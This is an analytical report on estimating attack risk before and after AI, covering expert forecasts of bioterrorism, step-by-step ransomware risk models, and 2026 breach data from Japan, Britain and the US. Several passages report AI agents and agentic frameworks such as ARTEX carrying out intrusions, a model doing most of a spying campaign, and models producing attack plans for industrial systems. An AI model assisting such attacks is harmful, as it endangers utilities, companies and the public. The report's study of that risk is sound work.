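The strongest evidence that cyberattacks on power grids are difficult comes from Ukraine. Russia had the motive, experienced hackers and years of practice, yet the outage from its largest known successful attack, in 2015, lasted six hours. After the full-scale invasion of February 2022, it had little reason to hold back. That April, Ukrainian officials and the security company ESET stopped an attack on an energy company that the officials said could have cut off power to two million people. Google's security analysts later reported that another attack caused an outage in October 2022, during a wave of missile strikes. Missiles and drones did far more damage than the cyberattacks. In November 2022, President Zelensky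 said that about ten million Ukrainians had no power, more than 40 times the number of customers cut off in 2015.

This evidence has limits. Russia may not have tried as hard as it could, because a country that can hit power stations with missiles has less need to attack them through computers. Ukrainian operators also had unusual experience of such attacks and a lot of foreign help. CCDCOE thinks the 2015 operation was most likely a test, so the attackers may have been able to cut power for longer than six hours.

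Volt Typhoon is the best evidence that attackers hold back. Intruders who keep access to a utility for five years without disrupting it are either unable to disrupt it or waiting. The American agencies judged that the group's targets made little sense for ordinary spying, which supports the view that it was waiting. But access to a utility's office computers is only an early step towards a blackout, and the public evidence doesn't show how many of the intruders could have taken the remaining steps. Governments also have good reasons to wait, since an attack on another country's grid could provoke military retaliation and would probably expose the access.

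Neither explanation fits criminals or lone attackers well. Ransomware groups make money from victims who can pay and recover, and they have little to gain from a long blackout that brings the FBI after them. The 2022 shootings suggest that cutting power to a small area required little skill, so such attacks must have been uncommon mainly because few people wanted to carry them out. Their effects stayed local at least partly because the rest of the grid could run without the damaged equipment.

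Restraint seems to limit attacks by the most capable governments more than difficulty does, while difficulty matters more for everyone else who might want a large blackout. If so, the pre-AI record is a poor guide to both groups. The governments' restraint depends on peace, so their yearly rate of attack could jump in a crisis even without new technology. The others fail for lack of skill, which is the part of the baseline that an AI model could most plausibly change.

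## Forecasts and risk models that assume no AI

Incident records, trials and audits don't provide some of the most important numbers, such as how many people will seriously attempt a large attack and how likely they are to succeed. Researchers estimate these numbers by asking experts for probabilities, or by dividing an attack into steps and estimating each one. Few researchers have asked forecasters to imagine a world without AI. Older forecasts can serve as a pre-AI baseline mainly because the people who made them didn't consider chatbots.

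### Forecasts whose dates have passed

In 2004 and 2005, US Senator Richard Lugar's office asked 132 specialists in weapons and national security how likely various attacks were, and 85 answered. On average, they gave a 19.7% chance of a major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths within five years, and a 32.6% chance within ten. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) re-examined the survey in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* and pointed out that none of the attacks it covered had happened.

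The averages are higher than the medians, which were 10% for five years and 20% for ten, because a minority gave very high figures. The ten-year answers ran from 0% to 100%. Across all the questions about attacks, 12.3% of the answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with 4.5% in the range just below and 3.7% in the one just above. Booker and colleagues think many people answered exactly 50%. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, and for a rare event such answers raise the average a lot.

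Lugar warned that the survey was not scientific, but most later documents that cited it left the warning out. His report also put the combined risk of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. Booker and colleagues could not work out where these figures came from. Someone may have combined the four medians as if the attacks were independent, which gives 48% and 67%.

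The WMD Commission, set up by the US Congress, made a more alarming forecast in December 2008. It said that unless the world acted decisively, it was "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013, and that the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear. The commission's *Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism* (2010), a report card on the government's progress, gives four reasons: terrorists were trying to get such weapons, the weapons suited their tactics, they had the organisation and reach to use them, and technology was creating more opportunities. These are reasons to worry, but they don't establish that the probability was above 50%. *Predicting Alarmism*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised the commission for not explaining in over 100 pages how it reached its forecast.

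It was also unclear what the forecast counted as an attack. Henry Sokolski, a member of the commission, said the government estimate behind the forecast would have included a single letter that killed one or several people, according to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*. By that definition, the forecast was much less alarming than it sounded. If the commission meant a mass-casualty attack, its forecast implied a yearly chance of about 13%, twice the upper bound estimated from fifty years without such an attack.

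Mauroni (2014), in *Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism*, noted that 2013 had ended without a terrorist attack on America with a weapon of mass destruction. The commission's forecast covered the whole world, but no biological or nuclear attack of the kind it described is publicly known elsewhere either. In 2013 two people, in separate cases, posted letters containing the toxin ricin to President Obama, but nobody was hurt. In January 2010 the commission thought the risk was still growing, and it gave the government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. This weakens one possible defence of the forecast, that the world acted decisively after the commission's warning.

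Biosecurity specialists were no less worried a few years later. In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) asked 59 of them to estimate the chance of a biological attack affecting at least 100 people within ten years. The participants answered anonymously, read one another's answers and could then change their own. Their final answers still ranged from 1% to 100% and averaged 57.5%. Those with a background in biology gave lower estimates.

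The historical record gives a much lower figure. Only one known terrorist attack between 1970 and 2014, the salmonella poisoning in Oregon, made at least 100 people ill. One attack in 45 years is a rate of 2.2% a year, or about 20% per decade. The specialists may have expected new technology to raise the risk, but their forecast implies a yearly rate almost four times as high. No such attack had become public by the end of the ten years.

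The Brier score is a common way to grade forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Event | Probability | Known to have happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey, average | Biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths within 5 years | 19.7% | No | 0.04 |
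| Lugar survey, average | The same within 10 years | 32.6% | No | 0.11 |
| WMD Commission | Terrorist use of a weapon of mass destruction by the end of 2013 | Over 50% | No | Over 0.25 |
| Boddie and colleagues, average | Biological attack affecting at least 100 people within 10 years | 57.5% | No | 0.33 |

The commission and the 2015 specialists did worse than a coin toss. But a few misses are weak evidence, especially as some of the forecast periods overlap. If the average ten-year forecasts from 2005 and 2015 had both been right, the chance of two decades in a row without an attack would still have been 0.674 × 0.425, or 29%. Scoring also favors people who dismiss a rare danger, since someone who always said 0% would have a perfect record until the first attack.

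### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 and ended about a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts, 14 of whom specialised in biological risk, and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier contests. The participants made forecasts, tried to persuade one another and then revised their answers. Williams reports the median forecasts in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

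| Question | Superforecasters | Biological risk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Chance that a natural pathogen does so | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| Expected biological attacks with over 1,000 deaths, by 2050 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Expected biological attacks with over 100,000 deaths, by 2050 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Expected laboratory escapes with over 1,000 deaths, by 2050 | 0.68 | 0.5 |

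The figures for attacks are the sum of the medians for governments and for other groups. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts the superforecasters' answers on engineered pathogens into yearly rates of 0.04% to 0.06%. A yearly rate of 0.05% for events that kill at least 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, means at least 40,000 expected deaths a year. The recorded average for bioterrorism is less than one death a year.

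The experts' answers are hard to reconcile. Their median forecast was that no biological attack would kill 100,000 people by 2050, yet they gave a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill some 80 million by 2100. They may have expected the danger to come from accidents or after 2050. Williams suggests that some participants didn't connect their overall estimates with their estimates for particular causes, or were thinking of causes the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. Some may also have given the most likely number of attacks, zero, instead of the expected number, which is 0.1 for a 10% chance of one attack.

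Only fourteen people took part, and just seven of them completed the final survey. Eight of the fourteen were graduate students, and the institute had recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, whose members probably worry more than most biologists do.

For most of the questions about attacks, the forecasters counted only past events that would have met the definition, and found none. They then adjusted their estimates from zero based on arguments. Those who expected more attacks thought technology would make pathogens easier to build, while those who expected fewer asked why anyone would choose a weapon so hard to aim.

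The institute wanted participants' best guesses about the real future, so the forecasts include whatever AI progress they expected, which was little. On four measures of AI progress whose outcomes are now known, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The tournament's forecasts are therefore fairly close to a pre-AI baseline, partly because participants underestimated AI progress.

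By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a good reason to use group medians. Accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with how much long-term danger a person saw, so it can't show whether 4% or 10% is the better estimate for engineered pathogens.

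### The 0.3% estimate

The most quoted recent figure comes from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

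The institute's 0.3% baseline is the experts' ordinary forecast for 2028, including the risk from any AI they expected by then. Most of them thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, so the figure probably includes only a little risk from AI. They might have given a slightly lower figure if asked about a world with no AI.

The historical record can't tell us which rate is right. The chance of fifty years without such an epidemic is:

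at 0.3% a year: 0.997⁵⁰ = 86%

at 1.5% a year: 0.985⁵⁰ = 47%

Fifty years without an event would be likely at the lower rate and unsurprising at the higher one, which is five times as large. That record would favour the lower rate by less than two to one. It would take about 250 such years to favour the lower rate by twenty to one.

The past fifty years may include a human-caused epidemic. The influenza of 1977 probably began with a vaccine trial or a laboratory leak, and the institute's later work counts accidental releases as human-caused. The epidemic killed about five people per 100,000, or roughly 200,000 if that death rate held worldwide. The chance of exactly one such epidemic in fifty years is 13% at the lower annual rate and 36% at the higher one, 1.5%. If 1977 counts, the record is therefore almost three times as likely at the higher rate. A laboratory origin for COVID-19 would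 further strengthen the case for the higher rate. Neither event would change the record of deliberate attacks, which is a good reason to ask about attacks and accidents separately.

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% partly reflects expectations about AI progress in general, not just AI's help with virology, because an expert who imagines AI passing a difficult test years early is also imagining a world where AI is advancing quickly. OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists by April 2025. If the experts' conditional forecasts were a good guide to their later beliefs, people asked after that date should have given a figure near 1.5%.

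Later that year, the institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for a study of the eight-week laboratory trial with novices. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report that the median forecast was again 0.3% for an outbreak in 2028 that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage. The respondents were partly different kinds of people from those in the earlier survey, and some may not have known about the o3 result. But forecasters seem to have been less alarmed when a model passed the test than when they had only imagined it.

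Respondents' answers varied widely around the median. A quarter gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, a two-hundredfold difference. After the trial found no clear benefit from AI, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% among the 65 people who answered again.

The drop from 57.5% in 2015 to 0.3% a year, or about 3% per decade, doesn't mean experts have become much calmer. The 2015 question was about 100 people affected, while the newer one is about 100,000 deaths. The older figure is also an average, which a few very high answers can raise, and the newer one is a median.

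### A ransomware attack in five steps

Risk modellers make smaller judgements than forecasters do. They estimate the probability of success at each stage of an attack separately, then multiply the probabilities. Murray and colleagues took the stages for their no-AI baselines from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 goals. They kept only the stages where a failure would end the attack, and assumed that an attacker has to succeed at all of them.

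These round numbers are illustrative. Ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year against small companies, and every attempt has five steps. The last column gives the largest factor by which AI could raise the overall success rate if it improved only that step.

| Step | Chance of success without AI | Effect of making the step certain |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | × 1.67 |
| Gaining wider access | 50% | × 2.00 |
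| Finding valuable data | 70% | × 1.43 |
| Copying the data | 65% | × 1.54 |
| Locking the computers | 80% | × 1.25 |

The overall chance of success is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.8, or about 11%, close to the one in ten that Murray and colleagues estimate in their ransomware model. The 2,000 attempts therefore lead to about 218 successful attacks. If 30% of the victims pay, the criminals collect about 66 ransoms, and the other 152 victims still have to repair their systems.

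Raising a step's success rate from 50% to 60% multiplies the overall chance of success by 1.2, while raising the 80% step to 90% multiplies it by only 1.125. AI therefore adds most at the steps where attackers without it fail most often, and testing AI on a step that criminals already manage easily reveals little about the danger. Small gains at several steps also multiply together, as they do across the factors of the risk formula.

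Uncertainty multiplies too. If each of the five chances could be ten percentage points too high or too low, the overall rate could be anywhere from 4.6% to 22.7%. With 5 to 20 groups making 50 to 800 attempts each, the number of successful attacks could then range from 12 to 3,600. The errors are unlikely to all point in the same direction, so Murray and colleagues use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each input from its plausible range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to show the spread of results.

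In this example, most of the spread comes from the number of attempts. Published counts of ransomware attempts differ by factors of many thousands because people count different things as attempts, and simulation cannot resolve that disagreement.

Multiplying the chances of success at each step also gives the wrong answer if the modeller ignores differences between attackers. Suppose half the groups are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 90% of the time, while the others succeed 30% of the time. The average for each step is 60%, and multiplying the two averages gives a 36% chance of completing both. The true figure is 45%, the average of 81% and 9%. The groups that pass the first step are mostly the skilled ones, so their chance at the second is 75%, not 60%. One remedy is to define each step's chance as the chance for attackers who have completed the earlier steps. Anterola and colleagues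 define it this way, but they acknowledge that their model uses the same chances for attackers of every skill level and neglects correlation between steps, so its estimates could still be wrong for this reason.

Attackers may also have more than one way to complete a step. If a fraudulent email works 30% of the time and a software flaw works 40% of the time, an attacker who can try both gets in 58% of the time, because both fail in 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, of cases. AI that doubled the chance of exploiting the flaw to 80% would raise the chance of getting in to 86%, about one and a half times as high, whereas a model that included only the software flaw would show the chance doubling.

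The no-AI values come from police forces, government agencies, security companies and the press. Murray and colleagues had one specialist review each baseline and usually accepted the suggested changes, so some numbers may depend on a single person's judgement. Much of their data comes from the two or three years before the study, after ChatGPT's release. They argue that AI was still too weak to help attackers much, which is more convincing for difficult break-ins than for phishing. They advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, and hope that publishing them will help other experts identify exactly where they disagree.

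Modellers can also start from the total cost of cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate from early 2026 of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate is based on a comparison of 27 earlier estimates and on scaled-up surveys of British businesses and American individuals. It includes spending on defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property. The total is about thirty times the $16.6 billion that victims reported to the FBI for 2024. If a developer used only reported losses as its baseline, the same added damage would therefore be a percentage increase about thirty times larger. Anterola and colleagues treat the $500 billion as a no-AI baseline, but criminals were already using AI by 2026, so it may be somewhat too high.

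### Why biology has no such model

When Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons, they identified the missing evidence but couldn't produce a usable number. Ransomware gangs succeed often enough for investigators to learn where attempts fail, and police records or insurance claims may reveal when a modeller's estimate is badly wrong. For biological attacks, almost every input is missing. Nobody knows how many people try, because those who give up at home leave no record. The laboratory trials cover only part of the work, and their participants didn't have to hide what they were doing. The deadliest biological attack by a terrorist killed five people, so estimates of the harm from a major one have to be based on natural epidemics.

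Suppose, as an invented example, that we guess the missing values. There is between one serious attempt per decade and ten per year, and each has between a one in 10,000 and a one in ten chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks per year is then between 0.00001 and 1. Fifty years without a successful attack rule out rates much above 6% a year, which still leaves a range from 0.001% to 6%, a factor of 6,000. The upper limit comes from the historical record and the lower one from a guess, so the model has added very little.

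The same uncertainty applies to AI's effect. If a trial proved that AI doubled the chance of success, AI could add as little as one attack every 100,000 years or as much as one every 17 years. A more precise trial wouldn't narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the baseline. Better information about how many people attempt such attacks would help, but most of that information is probably secret.

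### What expert judgement can replace

Experts can give estimates where no data exist, but they seldom find out whether their estimates about rare disasters were right. Their judgement is easier to trust on smaller questions that someone can check.

The laboratory trial provided one of these checks, because Parry and colleagues had respondents predict how many novices would complete the core tasks before the results came out. For novices with only the internet, the median forecast was 12%, and the actual result was 6.6%. The superforecasters predicted 8%. The virologists, who knew the work best, predicted 30%, perhaps because people who have mastered a skill often forget how hard it was to learn. The groups were small and the differences between them could be chance, but the result is a reason to be careful with specialists' estimates of what untrained people can do without AI.

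This kind of error can distort estimates of AI's effect. If specialists think 30% of novices would succeed without AI, then AI could at most roughly triple that rate. If the actual rate is 6.6%, AI could raise it up to fifteenfold. The virologists also overestimated the success rate of novices with AI, predicting 40% when the actual rate was 5.2%, so their two errors partly cancelled out in the comparison between the groups. The errors would not cancel out in their estimates of the total danger.

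The 15 respondents who predicted the trial best gave a median of 0.18% for a major outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for all respondents. The difference is small compared with the range of forecasts. Predicting whether students can keep cells alive is also quite a different skill from predicting whether anyone will want to start an epidemic.

Booker and colleagues recommend asking experts for a range and their reasoning, not just a single percentage. "Between 0.01% and 5%" conveys an expert's uncertainty better than "1%", and the reasoning shows whether two experts disagree about the biology or about people's motives. Lugar's staff mostly collected numbers without reasons, so nobody can now tell why one specialist said 0% and another 100%.

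Discussion can correct misunderstandings, but it can also make people agree for the wrong reasons. In the follow-up to the laboratory trial, respondents' estimates of outbreak risk moved much closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. The results were new evidence, but the forecasts were mostly the same guesses as before, so respondents may have learned less than the narrower range suggests.

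Murray and colleagues also tried replacing the experts with language models acting as specialists. The models' estimates were close to the experts' for the chances of success, but lower for AI's effect on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, and they were given with less uncertainty. Language models can produce thousands of estimates cheaply, but they were trained on the same published sources that the experts had read. Where those sources contain no data, as with the number of people who try to make a biological weapon, a model's estimate is a guess even if it is stated confidently.

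## Attack rates before and after AI tools spread

Computer attacks happen often enough for researchers to compare their rate before and after AI tools spread, whereas forecasters can only guess at rare events. Researchers extend the earlier trend to estimate how many attacks there would have been without the tools, then subtract that estimate from the actual number. They also look for other changes over the same period that could explain the difference. AI may be responsible for whatever those changes can't explain.

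### Choosing the trend and the date

The answer can depend on how researchers extend the trend. The losses that victims reported to the FBI rose from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2022, which is 43% a year or $2.27 billion a year. Both descriptions fit those two figures, but they lead to opposite conclusions about 2024:

| Assumed growth | Expected losses in 2024 | Actual losses | Difference |
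|---|---|---|---|
| 43% a year | $21.1 billion | $16.6 billion | $4.5 billion lower |
| $2.27 billion a year | $14.8 billion | $16.6 billion | $1.8 billion higher |

AI appears to have protected people if we assume constant percentage growth, but to have made things worse if we assume constant dollar growth. Four years of earlier data is too little to show which assumption is better.

A clear break in a trend may also have nothing to do with AI. The average delay Mandiant measured between a patch and the first attacks fell from 63 days in 2019 to 32 in 2022. If it had kept falling at the same percentage rate, it would have been about 25 days in 2023, but Mandiant reported five. AI models were still poor at hacking then, so the cause was probably something else, such as the mix of flaws in a small sample.

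The number of flaws may now matter more than the delay. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November 2026 that the Linux operating system's core project had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. But *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports a similar warning from the NCSC's technology chief about a surge of urgent updates.

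Researchers also have to decide when "after" begins. The NCSC (2024) annual review already described criminals using AI to increase the volume and impact of their attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a spying campaign in which its own model did most of the work. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* describes AI agents mapping targets, exploiting flaws and analysing what they found. A comparison between the summer and autumn of 2026 therefore starts from a period when attackers were already using AI, so it can show the effect of the newest tools but not of all the AI tools released since ChatGPT.

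### The autumn of 2026

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes the attackers' tools as agentic frameworks, which let an AI model carry out a break-in with little human help. Their developers mostly intended them for authorised penetration tests, but attackers combined them with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

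According to the NCSC, the frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. But none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The frameworks were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that stealthier ones might follow.

The FBI warned on 5 December that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Earlier that week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" such attacks. The FBI sees a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks" (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*), although people still choose the targets and supervise the work.

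Much of the concern is about ARTEX, a free AI penetration-testing tool released in July 2026. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that criminals were misusing it by August and that it disappeared from the software-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. Researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control pages exposed online between June and late November, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to security researchers, so the count measures how far the tool spread, not how many attackers used it.

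Neither the NCSC's "marked rise" nor the FBI's notice came with a count of incidents. Even a large rise in AI-assisted attacks does not necessarily mean more attacks overall. If criminals carry out 100 attacks a month and go from using AI in five of them to using it in 50, AI-assisted attacks rise tenfold but the total stays at 100. Measuring AI's effect therefore requires a count of all attacks, including those that involve no AI.

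### Japan's breach reports

Japan has better numbers because companies there must report breaches of personal data to a regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, within three to five days. The Commission (2026) received 514 reports of unauthorised access from April to June 2026, with no more than 185 in any month. In the first 16 days of October it received 830, or about 52 a day, roughly nine times the April to June rate of 5.6 a day.

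Reports were already increasing before October. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives 1,256 for the whole of the previous fiscal year, so even the spring rate was about 64% higher than the year before. From June to September, reports rose from 6.2 to 10.1 a day, or about 18% a month. Extending that trend gives:

expected in October: 10.1 × 1.18 ≈ 12 a day, or about 190 in 16 days

actual: 830, or 4.4 times as many

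The rise to October is ninefold when measured from spring, but only 4.4-fold when measured against the trend. The 4.4-fold figure may be too low, because ARTEX and similar tools could have caused some of the summer's growth.

Other counts also show a jump. Tokyo Shoko Research, a credit research company, counts the leaks and losses of personal data that listed companies and their subsidiaries announce. Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026), a Turkish news report, gives a much smaller increase.

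| Source | Earlier rate | October 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | 5.6 reports a day, April to June | 52 a day, first 16 days | 9.2 times |
| Tokyo Shoko Research | About 12 incidents a month, January to September | 109 | 9.3 times |
| Haberler | About 81 incidents in September | 193 | 2.4 times |

Tokyo Shoko Research's series goes back to 2012, and its previous record was 189 incidents in 2024. The first nine months of 2026 averaged slightly fewer incidents per month than 2024, so the series was not rising before October.

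One attack can produce several reports, however. A company and its contractor may both report the same breach, and one break-in at a shared supplier can affect thousands of customers. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a November attack on one information service that led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each company had filed its own report, that attack would have produced more reports than the Commission received from April to mid-October. Breaches at business cloud providers rose from fewer than ten a month until the summer to 52 in November, so part of the increase may come from attackers reaching more victims at once.

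The rise in the largest breaches is harder to explain by the way incidents are counted. Tokyo Shoko Research found three incidents between 2012 and 2025 that exposed at least ten million records. There were ten in the first ten months of 2026, six of them in October.

### What else changed

Japan's reporting duty already applied in spring, so it can't explain the jump. But the Commission issued a public warning on 7 October, and ministers and other agencies issued more that week. These warnings may have prompted some companies to check their systems and find older break-ins. By November the government had also asked 258 infrastructure operators to report incidents, which will complicate later comparisons.

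Comparing breaches of web systems with ransomware, which the new tools should affect less, helps test whether more diligent reporting explains the increase. According to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026), Japan's national cybersecurity office found that ransomware continued at a high level, while breaches involving web systems surged in October. More diligent reporting would probably have raised both, so the difference suggests that attacks on web systems actually increased.

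The office considered it highly likely that the attackers used AI to find and break into these systems. They searched widely for weak websites, then looked for databases and stole personal data fairly quickly. That pattern fits AI agents, but people using ordinary scanning software could produce it too.

Better detection could also raise the count of AI attacks even if attackers did nothing new. The frameworks are noisy, so defenders probably notice them more often than they notice a careful human intruder. The FBI has published 102 internet addresses and other signs of ARTEX activity, and organisations that search their records for these signs may identify old intrusions as AI-assisted.

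Geopolitical conflict is a strong alternative to AI as an explanation for attacks on infrastructure. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting such infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and linked about 75% of them to hostile states. A government may order more attacks because of a war or sanctions, whatever tools it has. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but will not change their goals much.

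Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) covers the same speech but gives a much shorter period. Two hundred incidents in a year is about 17 a month, while 200 in five months is 40 a month. If the shorter period is wrong, using it in a comparison with an earlier year would more than double the apparent rate.

The effect of criminal markets on attack rates is harder to separate from the effect of AI, because each makes the other more useful. Mirai spread after its code became public, which shows that a free tool can raise the attack rate without AI. ARTEX may have had some of the same effect just because it was free and easy to run, but it also needs a capable AI model, and criminals sell access to such models.

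AI probably caused a substantial part of the increase in Japan's web breaches. The timing fits, several counts jumped together, and ransomware didn't show the same surge. Nobody can say whether the right multiplier is two, four or nine, and other countries have not published comparable figures.

### Attacks on water utilities

American water utilities are a useful test case because attackers have already disrupted them without any known help from AI. In November 2023, hackers whom US agencies linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard took over industrial controllers at several utilities, including one in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The controllers were reachable from the internet and had a default password or none. Staff at Aliquippa switched to manual operation, and the water stayed safe.

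Another series of attacks began in the summer of 2026. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) reports that US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a common industrial device that had played a key role in the attacks. In some towns the hackers affected water pressure, and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. A British power plant reportedly shut down for four days around the same time.

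| Case | Public evidence of AI | Weakness | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US water utilities, 2023 | None | Exposed controllers with default or missing passwords | Some utilities switched to manual operation |
| US water utilities, 2026 | Official warning about an AI-generated script | Existing weaknesses in a common device | Pressure changes and boil-water advice |
| British power plant, 2026 | None specific to the plant | Not public | Four-day shutdown, no effect on wider supply |

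The official warning is good evidence that AI helped with some of the 2026 attacks on water utilities, but not that attackers used the same script against every affected utility. Security specialists told Sabin that AI had reduced the time and expertise hackers needed to understand specialised equipment, but had not fundamentally changed how they got in. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, an industrial security company, said attackers might previously have had to obtain a device or study its manuals.

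The 2023 attacks show that hackers could reach water utilities without help from AI, so some of the 2026 attacks might have happened anyway. Suspected Iranian hackers had studied American infrastructure for years, and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The hackers may therefore have become more willing to attack as well as more able. Mueller had only medium confidence that the same group was behind the American and British incidents.

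Tests of AI models can't show how much each change contributed. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems. Three produced working plans in about 90% of attempts, while the best American model with downloadable weights did so in 5.2%. The models were given information about their targets and only had to produce a plan. The results are evidence that some models could help an attacker, but they don't show how many attackers used them or whether the plans would have worked at a real utility.

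### Why old weaknesses and AI multiply

There is no single answer to whether AI or poor security is to blame for these attacks, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country has 10,000 computer systems with old, well-known weaknesses, and attackers find and break into 2% of them each year without AI and 20% with it. AI then raises the number of break-ins from 200 to 2,000 a year. Good maintenance would reduce the number of weak systems to 1,000, so even with AI, attackers would break into only 200 a year at the same 20% rate. Either removing AI or maintaining the systems well would therefore prevent 1,800 of the 2,000 break-ins.

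| Break-ins per year | 1,000 weak systems | 10,000 weak systems |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 | 200 |
| With AI | 200 | 2,000 |

The country now has 2,000 break-ins a year. Taking away AI would prevent 1,800 of them, and so would good maintenance. AI and poor maintenance therefore each account for 90% of the harm, and the shares add up to 180% because most of the break-ins need both.

This is why the NCSC can be right that good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen, even if AI caused most of the increase. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for longstanding weaknesses that AI can now find and exploit. The American rule on computer security at water utilities, which the government withdrew in 2023, might also have reduced the harm in 2026 without making any AI model less capable.

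AI's marginal risk therefore also depends on how well a country protected its systems beforehand. In the example, AI multiplies the rate of break-ins by ten in both countries, which adds 1,800 a year in the country with neglected systems but only 180 in the one with well-maintained systems.

Real attacks won't follow the table exactly. Attackers may reach the easiest systems first. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix their own weaknesses, which would move a country from the right-hand column towards the left. But small utilities have little time or money for repairs, and some can't easily switch off their equipment to update it.

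### Too few biological attacks to compare

For cyberattacks, the main difficulty is working out what caused an increase, but biological attacks are too rare for us to tell whether their rate has changed. The 33 biological attacks recorded between 1970 and 2019 average 0.66 a year. At that rate, we would expect 2.6 in the four years after ChatGPT's release, or 5.3 if AI had doubled the rate.

Chance could easily hide that doubling. If attacks are independent, it would take at least seven attacks in four years to rule out the old rate at the usual 5% level, and a doubled rate would have only a 28% chance of producing that many. The chance of reaching a sound conclusion is even lower because recorded attacks are not always independent. One person can be responsible for several, as with the anthrax letters.

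Rates of mass-casualty attacks are even harder to compare. Suppose the yearly rate was 1% before 2023 and AI immediately raised it to 10%. The chance of four years without an attack would fall from 96% to 67%, so the most likely outcome would still be no attacks.
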